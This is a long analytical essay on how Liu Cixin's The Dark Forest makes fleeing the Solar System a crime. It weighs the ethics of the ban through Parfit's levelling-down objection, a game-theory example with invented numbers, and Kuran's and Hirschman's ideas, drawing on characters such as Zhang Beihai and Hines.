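# Escapism as a crime in Liu Cixin's The Dark Forest

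## The alien invasion and how fleeing it becomes a crime

*Remembrance of Earth's Past* is a trilogy of science fiction novels by the Chinese writer Liu Cixin (Cixin Liu on English covers). It comprises *The Three-Body Problem* (serialised in a magazine in 2006 and published as a book in 2008), *The Dark Forest* (2008) and *Death's End* (2010). The story runs from humanity's first contact with an alien civilisation to the destruction of the Solar System and beyond. Early in the second novel, with an alien fleet on its way to take Earth, the United Nations outlaws any attempt to flee. The characters call the forbidden idea Escapism, and the ban remains important to the plot for centuries of story time.

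Such a gloomy premise was new in Chinese science fiction. In *Leaving Gaia behind*, Kaminski (2021) contrasts Liu with the writers of the 1950s, when politics left little room for pessimism and a typical story showed socialism succeeding on Mars. Liu's universe is closer to a Darwinian battleground. In the first novel, an astronomer, Ye Wenjie, loses faith in humanity after the violence of the Cultural Revolution and reveals Earth's position to Trisolaris, a planet about four light years away. Trisolaris has three suns, whose chaotic movements have repeatedly wrecked its civilisation. Its inhabitants want somewhere stable to live, so they send a thousand warships to Earth.

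The main action of *The Dark Forest* opens in Year 3 of the "Crisis Era", a calendar that counts from the discovery of the threat. Everybody knows the fleet is coming, but it is still 4.21 light years away and needs roughly four centuries to arrive, so nobody alive will see it. Its average speed over that distance is about one per cent of the speed of light.

The Trisolaran fleet will take four hundred years to arrive, which would be ample time to prepare if human science could keep advancing. The Trisolarans have blocked that progress with sophons, which are already on Earth. A sophon is a single proton that Trisolaran engineers have unfolded into two dimensions, covered with circuits and folded up again, so that it works as a supercomputer far too small to see. Sophons interfere with particle accelerators and scramble the results, which stops physicists from learning anything new about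 the basic structure of matter. They also watch everything on Earth and report it home instantly. In *Year 3, Crisis Era*, Macmillan's extract from the novel, the physicist Ding Yi goes on television to calm a public that has begun to blame sophons for deaths from leukaemia. He explains that sophons cannot kill anyone and that they do harm by spoiling experiments and spying on people.

Humanity has few defences against this. Its first planetary defence is an American anti-missile system with the interceptors re-aimed at space. When the system destroys a sheet of reflective film lost from the International Space Station, the news reports a successful test, but the officers on duty know that it fired because its software update was unfinished. Planning is also difficult because the enemy can read every document and overhear every meeting, so only thoughts stay private. Liu (2015), in *The Dark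 Forest, Prologue*, introduces this limit through a Trisolaran who fails to follow a fairy tale about a wolf disguised as a grandmother. Trisolarans display their thoughts to one another directly, so a wolf that talks to its prey makes no sense to them. The United Nations later tries to exploit this difference by appointing four Wallfacers, who each receive vast resources and must devise a defence plan without telling anyone what it is.

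Springer (2016), in *The Dark Forest*, reconstructs the reasoning for fleeing: a military victory would take breakthroughs in fundamental science, which the sophons prevent, so defeat looks certain and the only logical course left is to leave before the fleet arrives. Leaving also requires less new physics than winning. Kaminski notes that the novel's escape plan calls for space elevators and nuclear fusion engines. Both are feats of engineering that rest on physics people understood before the sophons came, and the space elevators exist by Year 12.

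The reasoning has a gap because it treats conquest and military victory as the only possible outcomes of the crisis. The plot eventually supplies a third, a truce maintained by a threat. But no character can foresee that in Year 3, and wanting to flee is sensible.

### What "Escapism" means

In everyday English, escapism means retreating into daydreams or entertainment, but the Chinese term, 逃亡主义 (*táowáng zhǔyì*), literally means "flight-ism", and *táowáng* means to flee as a fugitive does. Chinese readers took it in that sense. In *要求美国政府通过逃亡主义法案*, posted on the White House's public petition site, G.Y. (2013) asked the US government to pass an Escapism bill, arguing that humanity would lose the war and that "the only way to save human civilization is flight".

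In the novel, Escapism means both the view that some people should leave the Solar System to survive and any attempt to do so. The LitCharts study guide to *The Dark Forest* describes it as an impulse to get off Earth instead of staying to face the Trisolarans, and notes that Escapists are often defeatists as well.

Defeatism is a belief about how the war will end, and a person can hold it without wanting to flee. Wu Yue, a naval captain whom the Chinese military transfers to its new space force, is convinced that Trisolaran technology guarantees a Trisolaran victory. LitCharts recounts that when a colleague, Zhang Beihai, accuses him of defeatism in front of a meeting, Wu admits it and accepts that he should no longer serve. Wu has no plan to flee, though Zhang does and hides it for two centuries. Yang Jinwen, a retired schoolteacher in Beijing, is a lazier defeatist. He used to argue heatedly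 about world affairs, but he has stopped watching the news because he thinks nobody can do anything about the invasion, and he would rather watch football.

A person can also support Escapism without being a defeatist, though this is less common in the novel. Someone who thought Earth's future fleet had a fair chance of winning might still want to send a few ships away in case it lost, much as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. Triumphalism, the official creed of the period, holds that humanity can and will win. This directly contradicts defeatism, but it contradicts Escapism only if wanting a way out counts as evidence of expecting to lose, which the authorities assume in practice.

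### How the ban comes about

Fleeing is at first a respectable policy. Kaminski quotes an early proposal for starships "to enable a small portion of the human race to flee", so that human civilisation would not die out altogether. The developed nations were to pool their resources to build the technology, and in Kaminski's account the leaders of the major states initially agree to pursue interstellar travel.

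The trouble starts with technology. *Liu's "The Dark Forest" (2008)* (2021), a synopsis on a reader's blog, gives the fullest step-by-step account. In it, the Escapist movement asks the United States and Britain to share their technology with the rest of the world so that everyone has a fair chance at a future. The United States refuses, which ends hope of a single space force for the whole Earth. If only a few states can build starships, those states will presumably decide who boards them, so other countries could come to see a plan to save some of humanity as a plan to save some Americans. The agreement Kaminski describes and the refusal in the blog's account need not conflict, because governments can endorse a common goal and then disagree over who shares the technology.

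Meanwhile, the UN debates on Escapism reach ordinary people through television. Luo Ji, a drifting academic who will later become a Wallfacer, has them on in the background while he tells a woman how he once nearly became famous. The debates trouble Zhang Yuanchao more. He lives in a Beijing apartment block and has just retired from a chemical plant after more than four decades. He had always made a point of ignoring affairs of state, but now he can think of little else. "Humanity will be gone in four hundred years!" he tells his neighbour Yang Jinwen, who answers that the two of them will be gone in forty-odd. Zhang worries about his descendants, because his son has married and he expects a grandson before long.

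Zhang also complains, in a passage that LitCharts quotes, that the government declared a state of war too early and that "now people are only thinking of themselves". He then does something similar by putting money into an escape fund. According to SuperSummary's *The Dark Forest*, he does so because of an argument with Yang and a third neighbour, the coal-mine owner Miao Fuquan, about who deserves to leave and who should stay. Shi Xiaoming, the son of a policeman, Shi Qiang, talks him into it. The fund offers a reserved place aboard a refugee ship, but no such ship exists. Zhang is sixty and can hardly expect to use the ticket himself, so he is spending his retirement savings on a place for a great-great-grandchild.

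Soon afterwards Yang shows him a newspaper headline announcing that the United Nations has outlawed Escapism. The fund is now worthless, and Zhang has lost his money. In a later scene Shi Xiaoming, who sold the fund, expects a heavy sentence. His father has bent rules throughout his career but will not do so for this offence. "Any other crime, and I'd be able to work it out for you," he tells his son. The line is good evidence of how seriously the state takes the new offence, because the father knows what can normally be fixed.

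All the accounts support the claim that the United Nations, acting through its assembly of member states, makes Escapism unlawful, but they differ on how serious an offence it becomes. Kaminski writes that state leaders declare the escape plan "illegal", and the blog and LitCharts use that word or "outlawed". Springer writes that Escapism becomes "a crime against humanity". The accounts are compatible, since any crime against humanity is also illegal, but Springer's term is much stronger. International lawyers reserve it for extermination, enslavement and other large-scale attacks on civilians, so applying it to flight puts people who want to leave in the same class as people who commit massacres. Springer's version is probably the more exact one, because a summariser could easily shorten "crime against humanity" to "illegal", while a reviewer is less likely to have arrived at so specific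 a legal term by accident.

One fan site maintains that building escape ships was never illegal. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that the fund selling places on them became worthless, since it would have kept some value if anyone could lawfully build the ships. The site may still be partly right, because the nations go on building warships, and a warship able to cross the Solar System at speed can also leave it. The ban must therefore depend on what a ship is for. A declaration by the real General Assembly also would not, by itself, send anyone to prison; national governments would have to write the offence into their own law. Shi Xiaoming's fear of a heavy sentence suggests that China does so quickly in the novel.

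According to the blog, the UN's own reason for the ban was that Escapism destabilised society too much. The events of Year 3 show this on a small scale, with a rift between governments, a quarrel on a staircase and a market in imaginary tickets. LitCharts adds that flight drains resources from the war effort and that nobody can settle who should go when there is no room for everyone. Kaminski explains the fear of disorder more concretely, arguing that generations would have to sacrifice for ships that only a future elite would board, which could cause major unrest or even a world war. Springer sees equality as the root of the matter, since people who believe in equal human dignity will accept only that everyone leaves or that no one does. These other reasons, which are not attributed to the UN, explain why the ban could command support, but whether they justify it is a separate question.

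### The later story in outline

The ban dates from Year 3, centuries before the trilogy ends. Around Year 28, the concentration of resources on space causes the Great Ravine, an economic collapse and famine that kills more than half of humanity. Governments then put the living first, and the recovery leads to a leap in technology. By Year 205 most people live in underground cities, three space fleets are the great powers, and almost everyone expects to win. That confidence ends in the Doomsday Battle, when a single Trisolaran probe destroys nearly two thousand warships in half an hour. Some ships flee into deep space, including a group that calls itself "Starship Earth", which Chenchen Zhang (2023) discusses in *The ‘Three-Body Problem’, the Imperative of Survival*. The fugitives attack one another for supplies, and two ships, *Blue Space* and *Bronze Age*, survive. Luo Ji has meanwhile worked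 out that any civilisation whose location becomes known will be destroyed by another, the "dark forest" of the title. He threatens to broadcast the position of Trisolaris, which would also expose Earth, and the invasion fleet turns away. Deterrence keeps the peace into *Death's End*, and SuperSummary's *Death's End* describes how Luo Ji alone holds the power to send the broadcast. Deterrence fails after a younger engineer, Cheng Xin, takes over from him. The ship *Gravity* then sends the broadcast from deep space, and an unknown civilisation destroys Trisolaris within four years. The Solar System's location is now exposed too. People retreat to space cities sheltered by Jupiter and the other giant planets, and their government prohibits lightspeed ships. When the strike comes, it collapses the Solar System into two dimensions and kills almost everyone in it.

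## Should some leave when most cannot?

The case for the ban starts from the fact that any escape fleet humanity could build would hold only a tiny fraction of the people on Earth, so somebody would have to decide who boards. In *The Dark Forest*, the clearest statement of this selection problem comes from the enemy's side. The Trisolarans come to oppose human flight because they fear having a species that can hide its thoughts at large in space, and they order their human agents on Earth to stop it or slow it down. One agent tells them not to worry. They assume the obstacle must be technology or rivalry between countries, but he says it is that people will never agree on who goes and who stays. He argues that the values at stake helped human societies progress but will become a trap in the face of this disaster.

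### Who would get the places

An argument among three Beijing neighbours over dinner in Year 3 supports the agent's point. Yang Jinwen, the retired teacher, thinks the places should go to the most gifted, since the purpose of leaving is to carry on civilisation, and he doesn't see how a shipload of rich men would do that. Miao Fuquan, the mine owner, replies that everything has a cost and that he will pay for his family's future. He adds that Yang's son and daughter-in-law are scientists with doctorates, so a rule that favours talent would probably favour Yang's grandchildren. Zhang Yuanchao, who has neither money nor brilliant children, asks whether his family line deserves to end because he is poor, and storms out.

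The comic scene raises a real difficulty. Yang and Miao each defend the rule that would save their own descendants, but neither rule gives Zhang a reason to help build the ship. He would have to contribute through taxes and years of rationing, and would get nothing back. Kaminski places the trilogy among recent stories of one-way journeys in which the point of departure disappears, so migration is about survival and no longer about colonial expansion. Unlike a country that paid for colonies and could at least hope for trade, people who pay for an escape ship can hope only that strangers will remember them.

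Springer traces the demand that all go or none to a belief in equal dignity. In an age of kings, he writes, the nobles would have packed up their relatives and the crown jewels and left the commoners to die, but people can't accept that so easily after the American and French Revolutions and the rise of humanism. Like the Trisolarans' agent, he calls these ideals a trap, and he sees humanity defending them "even unto extinction", though he describes this outcome more than he praises it. In a later conversation about *Death's End*, McCombs and Springer discuss what use principles are if standing by them ends human civilisation.

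But a lottery would treat people as equals and still save some of them, so equality does not require "all or none". Its problems are mostly practical. A ship on a voyage of centuries needs doctors and reactor engineers, and if the organisers reserve places for them, Yang's rule applies again to part of the ship. Someone also has to run the draw. In Year 3 the states best able to build starships have refused to share the technology, so it is hard to see why a farmer in a country without a space programme would trust them to include him. A ban requires less trust, because a departing starship is difficult to hide.

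Distrust of this kind can do damage long before any ship is ready. The quarrel that ends hope of a united space force starts with reports that the United States and Russia are secretly planning to flee. Developing countries demand access to technology, citing the drug companies that gave up their patent rights on AIDS treatments in Africa under public pressure. The United States and Britain veto even a narrower proposal from China and Russia to share technology only among the permanent members of the council that runs Earth's defence. Shi Xiaoming, the escape-fund salesman, adds that poorer states are threatening to leave the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and that the world may be at war before the aliens arrive. He may be exaggerating, since he is selling passage off the planet and wants Earth to sound dangerous. The account of the veto is more reliable because it comes from a news broadcast.

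Even if nobody rioted, flight could still weaken the defence. The people best able to leave are those whose money, factories and engineers the defence needs most. A government with its own way out has less reason to care about the quality of the fleet at home. Other governments will notice and start building their own ships, and each new project takes more away from the common effort. McCombs and Springer describe a similar pattern on a far larger scale at the close of *Death's End*. Millions of civilisations, which Springer calls "Escapist civilizations", have taken shelter in small private universes built with matter from the main one. Together they have removed so much that the main universe can no longer collapse and begin again, and if they keep that matter, their private universes will die too.

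### The false alarm

*Death's End* depicts an early attempt at mass escape. In the eighth year after the broadcast that exposes Earth's position, news spreads that a warning station has detected an object moving at the speed of light. No government has confirmed the report, and estimates of the time left range from a few hours to a month. A ship could shelter behind Jupiter when the object hits the Sun, but the trip takes at least twenty-five days. People rush to the spaceports anyway. Flying cars jam the air, and one hits a building and explodes. Cheng Xin goes with AA, her friend and the head of her company, who brings a laser rifle because she expects a crowd.

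At the spaceport, a teacher begs Cheng Xin and AA to take her pupils, who are about ten years old. The children were supposed to be in orbit for a space camp, but after the alarm other people went in their place. The company's shuttle has eighteen seats, but the ship waiting in orbit has only five of the capsules that keep passengers alive under full acceleration. Cheng Xin and AA need two of them, so three children can come.

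The teacher can't bring herself to choose which children will go, and Cheng Xin, who asked AA to take them, doesn't choose either, so AA gives the children a quiz. She first asks how many times a lamp will have flashed after two minutes if it first flashes after one minute and each later interval is half the one before. Then she asks for a way to time fifteen minutes with a rope of uneven thickness that takes an hour to burn, and finally which number follows 82, 50 and 26. The first child to answer each question correctly gets a place. AA tells Cheng Xin afterwards that she gave them a chance, and that survival takes competition.

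Here AA applies Yang's rule on a small scale, and she applies it badly. A boy wins his place by proposing to fold the rope so that its ends meet and then light it at both ends. That works only if the two halves take equally long to burn, and with an uneven rope they may not. AA accepts the answer and lets the boy board. Liu may have missed the flaw. Still, any test of merit that officials drew up in a hurry would probably contain similar mistakes, and children who lost places because of them would have no appeal.

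Cheng Xin and AA's shuttle has twenty-nine launches ahead of it when other crews stop waiting. SuperSummary describes some ships launching early, melting the ground beneath them, killing bystanders and leaving other ships unable to move. The spaceport's launch pads have cooling pools to prevent this. AA wants to launch early too, but Cheng Xin refuses. A second report later establishes that the alarm was false. By then everyone has seen that the rich and powerful can get away in an emergency, and opinion turns against research into lightspeed ships, which would widen the gap between them and everyone else.

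The episode is mixed evidence for the ban. It supports the claim that a scramble for a few places will kill people, and it shows that a rumour is enough to start one. But none of the ships at the spaceport can travel at lightspeed, and the deaths happen because crews ignore the rules for leaving safely. A government could draw the opposite lesson and build more ships, assign seats in advance and guard the launch pads.

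### The case for letting some go

Zvi Mowshowitz, an American blogger who reviewed the whole trilogy, regards the thinking behind the ban as evil. He compares the situation to the *Titanic*. When there are too few lifeboats, people can argue about whether women and children should go first or whether ticket class should matter, but nobody should respond by sinking the ship with everyone aboard. At a minimum, he writes, you hold "a lottery or a mad race for the boats". He also hopes that Liu is wrong about people. He thinks only a few fanatics would rather see everyone die, and that humanity, given enough time and technology, would get some people out, even if it handled the choice badly.

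The false alarm shows what a mad race might look like, so the lottery is the better half of his suggestion. The comparison is also weak because the *Titanic*'s lifeboats already existed, and launching one did not make the ship sink faster. In Year 3 nobody has built the escape ships, and each would take labour and materials from the defence.

Mowshowitz's plan for the four centuries partly addresses this. He would invest in science and economic growth first, send as many people as possible out of the Solar System as soon as ships could carry them, and build the war fleet only in the last fifty years. On that schedule, the escape ships and the warships would hardly compete. He expects the attempt to escape to teach people useful things even if it fails. The plot of *Death's End* supports him, because the lightspeed research that governments suppress turns out to be essential to shielding the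 Solar System.

The Trisolarans' attitude is also awkward for the ban's supporters. The invaders want human flight stopped, and they plan to split their fleet at the edge of the Solar System to surround it. Their agent points out that this would be too late to catch anyone who had left early. This suggests that an early departure had a real chance, though it doesn't prove that flight would be good for those who stay behind.

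It is hard to say how good the fugitives' chance of survival would be. A news broadcast in the novel lists three options. Reaching a new planet would require speeds that human engineers are unlikely to achieve in time. Living aboard ship permanently would require a sealed ecosystem far beyond current abilities. The most realistic option, according to the broadcast, is to wait in space until the Trisolarans have settled in, and then ask to come back. When some ships escape two centuries later, their crews attack one another for supplies.

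The core of Mowshowitz's complaint is what philosophers call the levelling-down objection. The British philosopher Derek Parfit named it in his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*. If inequality is bad in itself, then a misfortune that drags the better-off down to everyone else's level is in one way an improvement, although it helps nobody. On this view, to use Parfit's example, there would be something good about blinding the sighted even if their eyes were of no use to the blind, and most people find that absurd. Similarly, forbidding a ship to leave when its departure would leave the others no worse off takes away some people's chance of survival without giving it to anyone else.

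Egalitarians can reply that equality is one value among several. Blinding the sighted would make people more equal but would be far worse overall, so egalitarians don't have to recommend it. The American philosopher Larry Temkin has also attacked the objection's assumption that an outcome can't be worse in any respect unless it is worse for someone. He imagines an afterlife in which sinners fare better than saints. Many people would find something bad in that, even if nobody were worse off for it. These replies defend equality well as a value, but they don't justify the ban. If equality counts for something and lives count for much more, some people should still go.

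A more promising defence of the ban is that it is unjust for a few to escape at the expense of the rest, even if inequality is not bad in itself. Parfit accepted that his objection does not apply to views of this kind, which condemn inequality only when it comes from wrongdoing. If everyone pays for the ships, and those who stay are then less able to resist the invasion, stopping the ships benefits them and so isn't levelling down. This defence therefore depends heavily on how much the leavers take from the others.

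### An example with invented numbers

This example uses invented numbers only to show how the arguments fit together. Humanity is divided into ten equal blocs. Each bloc that stays adds 5 percentage points to the chance that the defence succeeds, so if all ten stay, everyone has a 50% chance of survival. A bloc has a 60% chance of survival if it flees alone, and 5 percentage points less for each other bloc that flees.

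If *k* of the other blocs have fled, a bloc that stays has a chance of 50 − 5*k* per cent, and a bloc that flees has a chance of 60 − 5*k* per cent. Fleeing is therefore 10 points better whatever the others do, but if every bloc flees, each ends up with 60 − 45 = 15%. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off than if they had all held back. A ban that works raises everyone's chance from 15% to 50%. It needs serious penalties because each bloc would still gain 10 points by cheating, and this may be the best explanation of why the United Nations treats Escapism as such a grave crime.

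| | Chance for a bloc that stays | Chance for a bloc that flees | Average chance per person | Chance that some humans survive, if outcomes are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All stay | 50% | – | 50% | 50% |
| One flees | 45% | 60% | 46.5% | 78% |
| All flee | – | 15% | 15% | 80% |

The right-hand column contains the case against the ban. If one bloc flees and nine stay, the defence fails with probability 0.55 and the escape fails with probability 0.40. If these outcomes are independent, the chance that some humans survive is 1 − 0.55 × 0.40 = 78%, against 50% under the ban. This result depends only partly on independence, because the chance of survival can't fall below the escaping bloc's own 60%, however closely the outcomes are linked. Independence matters much more when all ten blocs flee. Ten independent attempts at 15% give an 80% chance that at least one succeeds, but if one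 design fault or pursuing fleet could doom every ship, the true figure might be as low as 15%.

Suppose the blocs in this example draw lots for the right to leave. Before the draw, everyone's chance of survival is 46.5%, so each person gives up 3.5 points of their own chance and humanity's chance rises by 28 points. Anyone who cares about humanity as a whole would probably think this worthwhile. But the moment after the draw is dangerous, because the chance of survival for the nine losing blocs has just fallen to 45%. They would gain 5 points by stopping the ship and 10 by building one of their own.

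If the defence is hopeless, most of the case for the ban fails. Staying adds nothing to anyone's chances, and the ban leaves everyone with no chance of survival. A ship that might escape would help its passengers without reducing anyone else's chances, so forbidding it is pure levelling down. The fear of disorder still has some force, because the fleet is four centuries away and a war over places on the ships would kill people who could otherwise have lived out their lives in peace.

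Two people who agree completely about fairness could still disagree about the ban if they differ on how likely the defence is to work, or on whether humanity's survival matters apart from each person's chance of surviving. In Year 3, the evidence about the defence favours the Escapists, because the sophons have blocked the physics that a victory would need. Zhang Beihai, the novel's main advocate of flight, reasonably concludes that the war is lost. But someone who put the odds of a successful defence at 50%, as in the example, could reasonably support the ban.

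More evidence would not settle the disagreement about how much humanity's survival matters. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compares peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He expects most people to think the difference between the first two is greater. He thinks the difference between the second and third is much greater, because the survivors could rebuild and civilisation might last for a very long time. A reader who agrees with him will want at least one ship to leave, even if that leaves those who stay somewhat worse off. A reader who cares mainly about the people alive now and their families has much less reason to support it. Zhang Yuanchao, for example, bought his ticket for his own great-great-grandchild, and would take little comfort if the ship carried Yang Jinwen's descendants instead.

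## What the ban does to those who disagree

The vote to outlaw Escapism gives nobody a new reason to expect victory. An officer who already thought the war was lost presumably still does, but he has a new reason to hide it. In *The Dark Forest*, the Chinese naval officer Zhang Beihai and the British neuroscientist Bill Hines both reach positions of great trust while hiding their conviction that humanity will lose.

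### An officer who denounces his own opinion

In Year 3, Zhang Beihai is the political commissar of an unfinished aircraft carrier, responsible for the crew's morale and loyalty. His captain, Wu Yue, has worked beside him for years without finding out what he wants. In the Macmillan extract, Wu thinks whatever Zhang does is correct but suspects it is never what Zhang really wants to do. Wu once raised this with Zhang's father, a general, who admitted he didn't know what his son was thinking either.

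Moegirlpedia, a Chinese fan encyclopedia, has the fullest chronology of Zhang's life. At the start of the crisis, Zhang and his father attend several seminars of the Future Historians, a school of scholars who try to forecast history, and come away certain that humanity will be defeated. LitCharts describes the father as a member of the group and includes the Great Ravine among its forecasts. In their last conversation before his father dies, Zhang resolves to help part of humanity escape.

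Zhang Beihai can't flee the solar system soon. General Chang Weisi, the head of China's new space force, tells its first officers that basic research will take at least fifty years, usable spacecraft another hundred, and a full fleet another 150 after that. Zhang has to make sure the future fleet can travel between the stars, and he has to be alive and trusted when it is ready.

Zhang Beihai earns trust by posing as a triumphalist. He accuses Wu Yue of defeatism, an opinion he secretly shares, and Wu loses his career. He calls Wu's faith in superior Trisolaran technology "technofetishism" and, LitCharts reports, says it ignores human determination and grit. Two centuries later, he argues the reverse to defend his own flight. In a passage quoted by SuperSummary, he says that "fundamental theory determines everything" and that, although Genghis Khan's cavalry moved as fast as twentieth-century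 armoured units and Song dynasty crossbows had the range of assault rifles, neither could compete with a modern army.

Zhang commits murder to get the engine he wants, a fusion engine that pushes with radiation and carries no propellant. An ordinary rocket has to carry the material it throws out behind it. Even if the exhaust left at 1,000 kilometres a second, more than two hundred times faster than a chemical rocket's, the standard rocket equation gives about 19 tonnes of propellant for each tonne of ship to reach one per cent of the speed of light, and about 400 tonnes if the ship must also stop at the other end. A fleet that expects to fight near home can use such an engine, but a ship leaving for another star probably can't. Three senior figures in the space industry oppose the radiation engine, so in Year 12 Zhang kills them in orbit, using bullets made from meteorites to make the deaths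 look like an accident. Moegirlpedia says that some innocent officials died with them.

After that, Zhang does not need to ask for an escape ship, because he can use a warship that the fleet will build. He proposes that political officers travel to the future in hibernation to strengthen morale before the final battle. The space force puts him in command of the first group, and he enters hibernation that winter. His wife dies in Year 47 and his daughter in Year 81. Only General Chang Weisi suspects him. Chang opposes his going, then hints at doubts about Zhang's convictions in a letter of introduction to the commanders of the future, who ignore the hint. Chang may have been vague because he had no proof, and an open charge of defeatism would have ruined an officer with a spotless record.

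### Why the authorities misread opinion

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran calls behavior like Zhang's preference falsification. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes him defining it as the selection of "a public preference that differs from one's private preference". The private preference is what the person would express without social pressure. Kuran also writes about knowledge falsification, in which people misstate what they believe to be true. Zhang does both by hiding his wish to flee and his expectation of defeat.

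Policymakers who rely on what people say will then misjudge what they think. Kuran explains how large this error can become by supposing that each person speaks up only after enough others have. Imagine ten officers who all privately expect defeat. One will say so regardless of what the others do. Two will say so once two others have, another needs to hear three, another four, and so on up to nine. Only the first officer speaks, so a general counting opinions would find one defeatist in ten. But if one of the officers waiting for two voices became slightly braver and needed only one, he would speak, the other would follow, and soon all ten would speak.

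Wu Yue answers honestly despite the consequences. His removal makes the force look more united, but it also shows everyone else what happens to people who answer honestly, so they will probably wait until more people speak up before doing so themselves. Liu doesn't say how many officers agree with Wu Yue. Official optimism fails to cure defeatism, though, since Hines can point to a recent rise in it some years after the ban.

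Kuran's idea explains much less about Year 205. By then most people have lived with prosperity and a huge fleet, and they sincerely believe humanity will win.

### Hines and the mental seal

Hines, one of the four Wallfacers, works with his wife, the neuroscientist Keiko Yamasuki, on his declared project of raising human intelligence. According to LitCharts' *Keiko Yamasuki Character Analysis*, he announces that their research has accidentally produced a way to create a judgement directly in a person's brain. He offers to use this "mental seal" to give members of the space force an unshakable faith in victory. The couple open a "Faith Center", where soldiers come alone at first and later in groups, and their mood changes immediately after treatment. Their visits are evidence that the unity was thin, since a soldier already sure of winning would hardly need a machine to make him believe it.

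Keiko exposes her husband, Hines, in Year 205, at the hearing that ends the Wallfacer Project. She is his Wallbreaker, assigned by the Trisolarans' human followers to uncover his plan. According to LitCharts' *Escapist Term Analysis*, she explains that Hines was always a defeatist and an Escapist and that the seal was deliberate. A tiny change in its code, which even the sophons missed at first, made it implant the opposite of what he had promised. SuperSummary describes the result as faith in Escapism, but strictly speaking the machine implants a certainty of defeat, which Hines expects will make people want to flee. Keiko worked out his plan from the eyes of the Imprinted, which reminded her of his.

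Hines's deception goes further than that of Zhang, who lies only about his own beliefs. Hines implants a belief in defeat in volunteers who had asked for faith in victory, and their records give them perfect cover because they show the original request. The authorities have since made the seal illegal, but Hines secretly built four extra machines and distributed them among the Imprinted. Nobody can tell whether the group still exists or who belongs to it.

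### The flight of *Natural Selection*

Any captain might now be Imprinted, and a captain controls a ship that can leave the Solar System. While they investigate, the fleets therefore transfer their captains' authority to officers who can't have had the treatment. Zhang's group qualifies because its members went into hibernation before Hines built the machine. Zhang becomes acting captain of *Natural Selection*, the flagship of a squadron in the Asian Fleet. Its regular captain, Dongfang Yanxu, gives him a pistol and tells him to shoot her if he finds she is a defeatist or an Escapist. When the investigation makes her think of retiring, he tells her a soldier has to bear scrutiny.

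Dan Wang, in *Liu Cixin's Three Body Trilogy*, complains that the governments in these novels give enormous power to people they haven't thoroughly vetted. The fleet does vet Zhang, but for the wrong thing. Because he has been in hibernation since Year 12, no machine can have put the belief in defeat into his head. He could still have reached it on his own, and people of his generation had more reason to do so than people who grew up with the great fleet. His record as a triumphalist doesn't rule this out, because a defeatist who wanted to stay in the service would have tried to build the same record.

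Once he has the captain's privileges, Zhang spends ten minutes in the control room and sets the ship to its highest acceleration, on a course directly away from the Trisolaran fleet. When he comes out, the officers ask whether he is Imprinted or works for the Trisolarans, and he says neither. He tells them everyone must enter the "deep-sea state", asleep in a protective fluid, because the acceleration would otherwise break their bodies apart. Dongfang Yanxu orders the crew to obey.

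The ship reaches one per cent of the speed of light and uses so much fuel that it can't return. When Zhang contacts the fleet, he denies being a traitor. He says that humanity is certain to lose the Doomsday Battle and that he wants some people to survive it. The officer replies that this makes him a defeatist and an Escapist, which is true but doesn't answer his argument. In Moegirlpedia's account, Zhang explains himself to Dongfang Yanxu by saying that there are no permanent enemies or comrades, only permanent duty. He later gives up control of the ship. Four warships set out after it but can't catch it until it slows down.

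### The Doomsday Battle

In Year 205, almost all the visible evidence counts against Zhang's forecast, and he admits that the situation looks good. People expect only about 300 Trisolaran ships to arrive, and Earth has over a thousand more ships than that. One Trisolaran ship stops slowing down with the rest and will reach Earth fifty years early, which the public takes as a sign that the aliens want to negotiate. A small probe is already arriving, and all three human fleets go out together in a rectangular formation to meet it.

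Ding Yi, the physicist who calmed television viewers in Year 3, has also hibernated, and he leads the inspection of the droplet-shaped probe. According to LitCharts, its surface stays mirror-smooth under any magnification, and a blow from a rock pick leaves no mark. The strong interaction, the force that binds atomic nuclei, holds its material together, so nothing in the Solar System can damage it. Ding Yi understands this too late, and the probe vaporises his ship. It then rams the other ships one after another, piercing their fusion engines. It destroys the first hundred in two minutes, while the crews search for an attacker that doesn't appear on their radar.

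Zhang's forecast comes true for roughly the reason he gave, since the probe is a product of the basic physics that humanity lacked.

His ship survives because it is far away, and its four pursuers survive because they have gone to arrest him. Chenchen Zhang puts each crew at about 2,000, so some 10,000 people survive the battle because of the flight and the attempt to punish it, though most of them die later when the ships turn on one another. Two other ships, *Quantum* and *Bronze Age*, are in the battle but escape. Ding Yi had advised *Quantum*'s captain to prepare to leave suddenly for deep space in case the meeting went wrong.

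### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguishes two active responses to discontent with an organisation, voice (staying and complaining) and exit (leaving). States have often treated exit as a crime, and First Things' *Exit and Voice* cites his remark that it is called desertion, defection and treason.

Hirschman's work also contains an argument for the ban. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he observes that the members who care most about quality may be the first to leave, depriving an organisation of its best critics. By this reasoning, keeping talented engineers on Earth could give them a strong motive to find faults in the defence and insist that someone fix them. But leaving doesn't always weaken protest. Hirschman's 1993 essay *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* describes how mass flight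 and mass protest combined to bring down the East German government in 1989, although people had mostly experienced them as alternatives before.

Banning escape can improve the defence only if people are allowed to say that the defence is failing. In the novel, an officer who says so is labelled a defeatist, and the authorities treat defeatism as a step towards Escapism. Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, a short guide to Hirschman's book, calls it a sign of oppression when people can neither leave nor speak. Wu Yue loses his post after speaking openly, while Zhang pretends to agree until he can leave.

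Humanity suffers for this in the Doomsday Battle. Zhang has a good argument that numbers can't make up for the physics humanity lacks, and an admiral who took it seriously might have kept half the fleet away from the probe. But Zhang spends his career in the service telling people the opposite. Ding Yi's advice to *Quantum* shows what expressing a doubt in time could achieve. It also shows that some doubts were still safe to express, at least for a famous physicist recommending a precaution.

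The ban is only one cause of Zhang Beihai's silence. Chenchen Zhang notes that he hides his plans from the Trisolarans as well as from other people. He would have had that motive for secrecy even if Escapism had been legal, but a legal escape programme would have spared him from stealing a ship.

### The people Zhang never asked

Zhang murdered three people who had only argued for a different engine, so he punished disagreement far more harshly than the authorities punished Wu. He also took the crew of *Natural Selection* away for ever from the homes they had joined the fleet to defend. He is easy to admire because he turns out to be right, and according to SuperSummary, the crews of all five ships give him command after the battle. This is a real endorsement, but it is weak evidence that they would have agreed beforehand, when they had a fleet and a planet to go back to.

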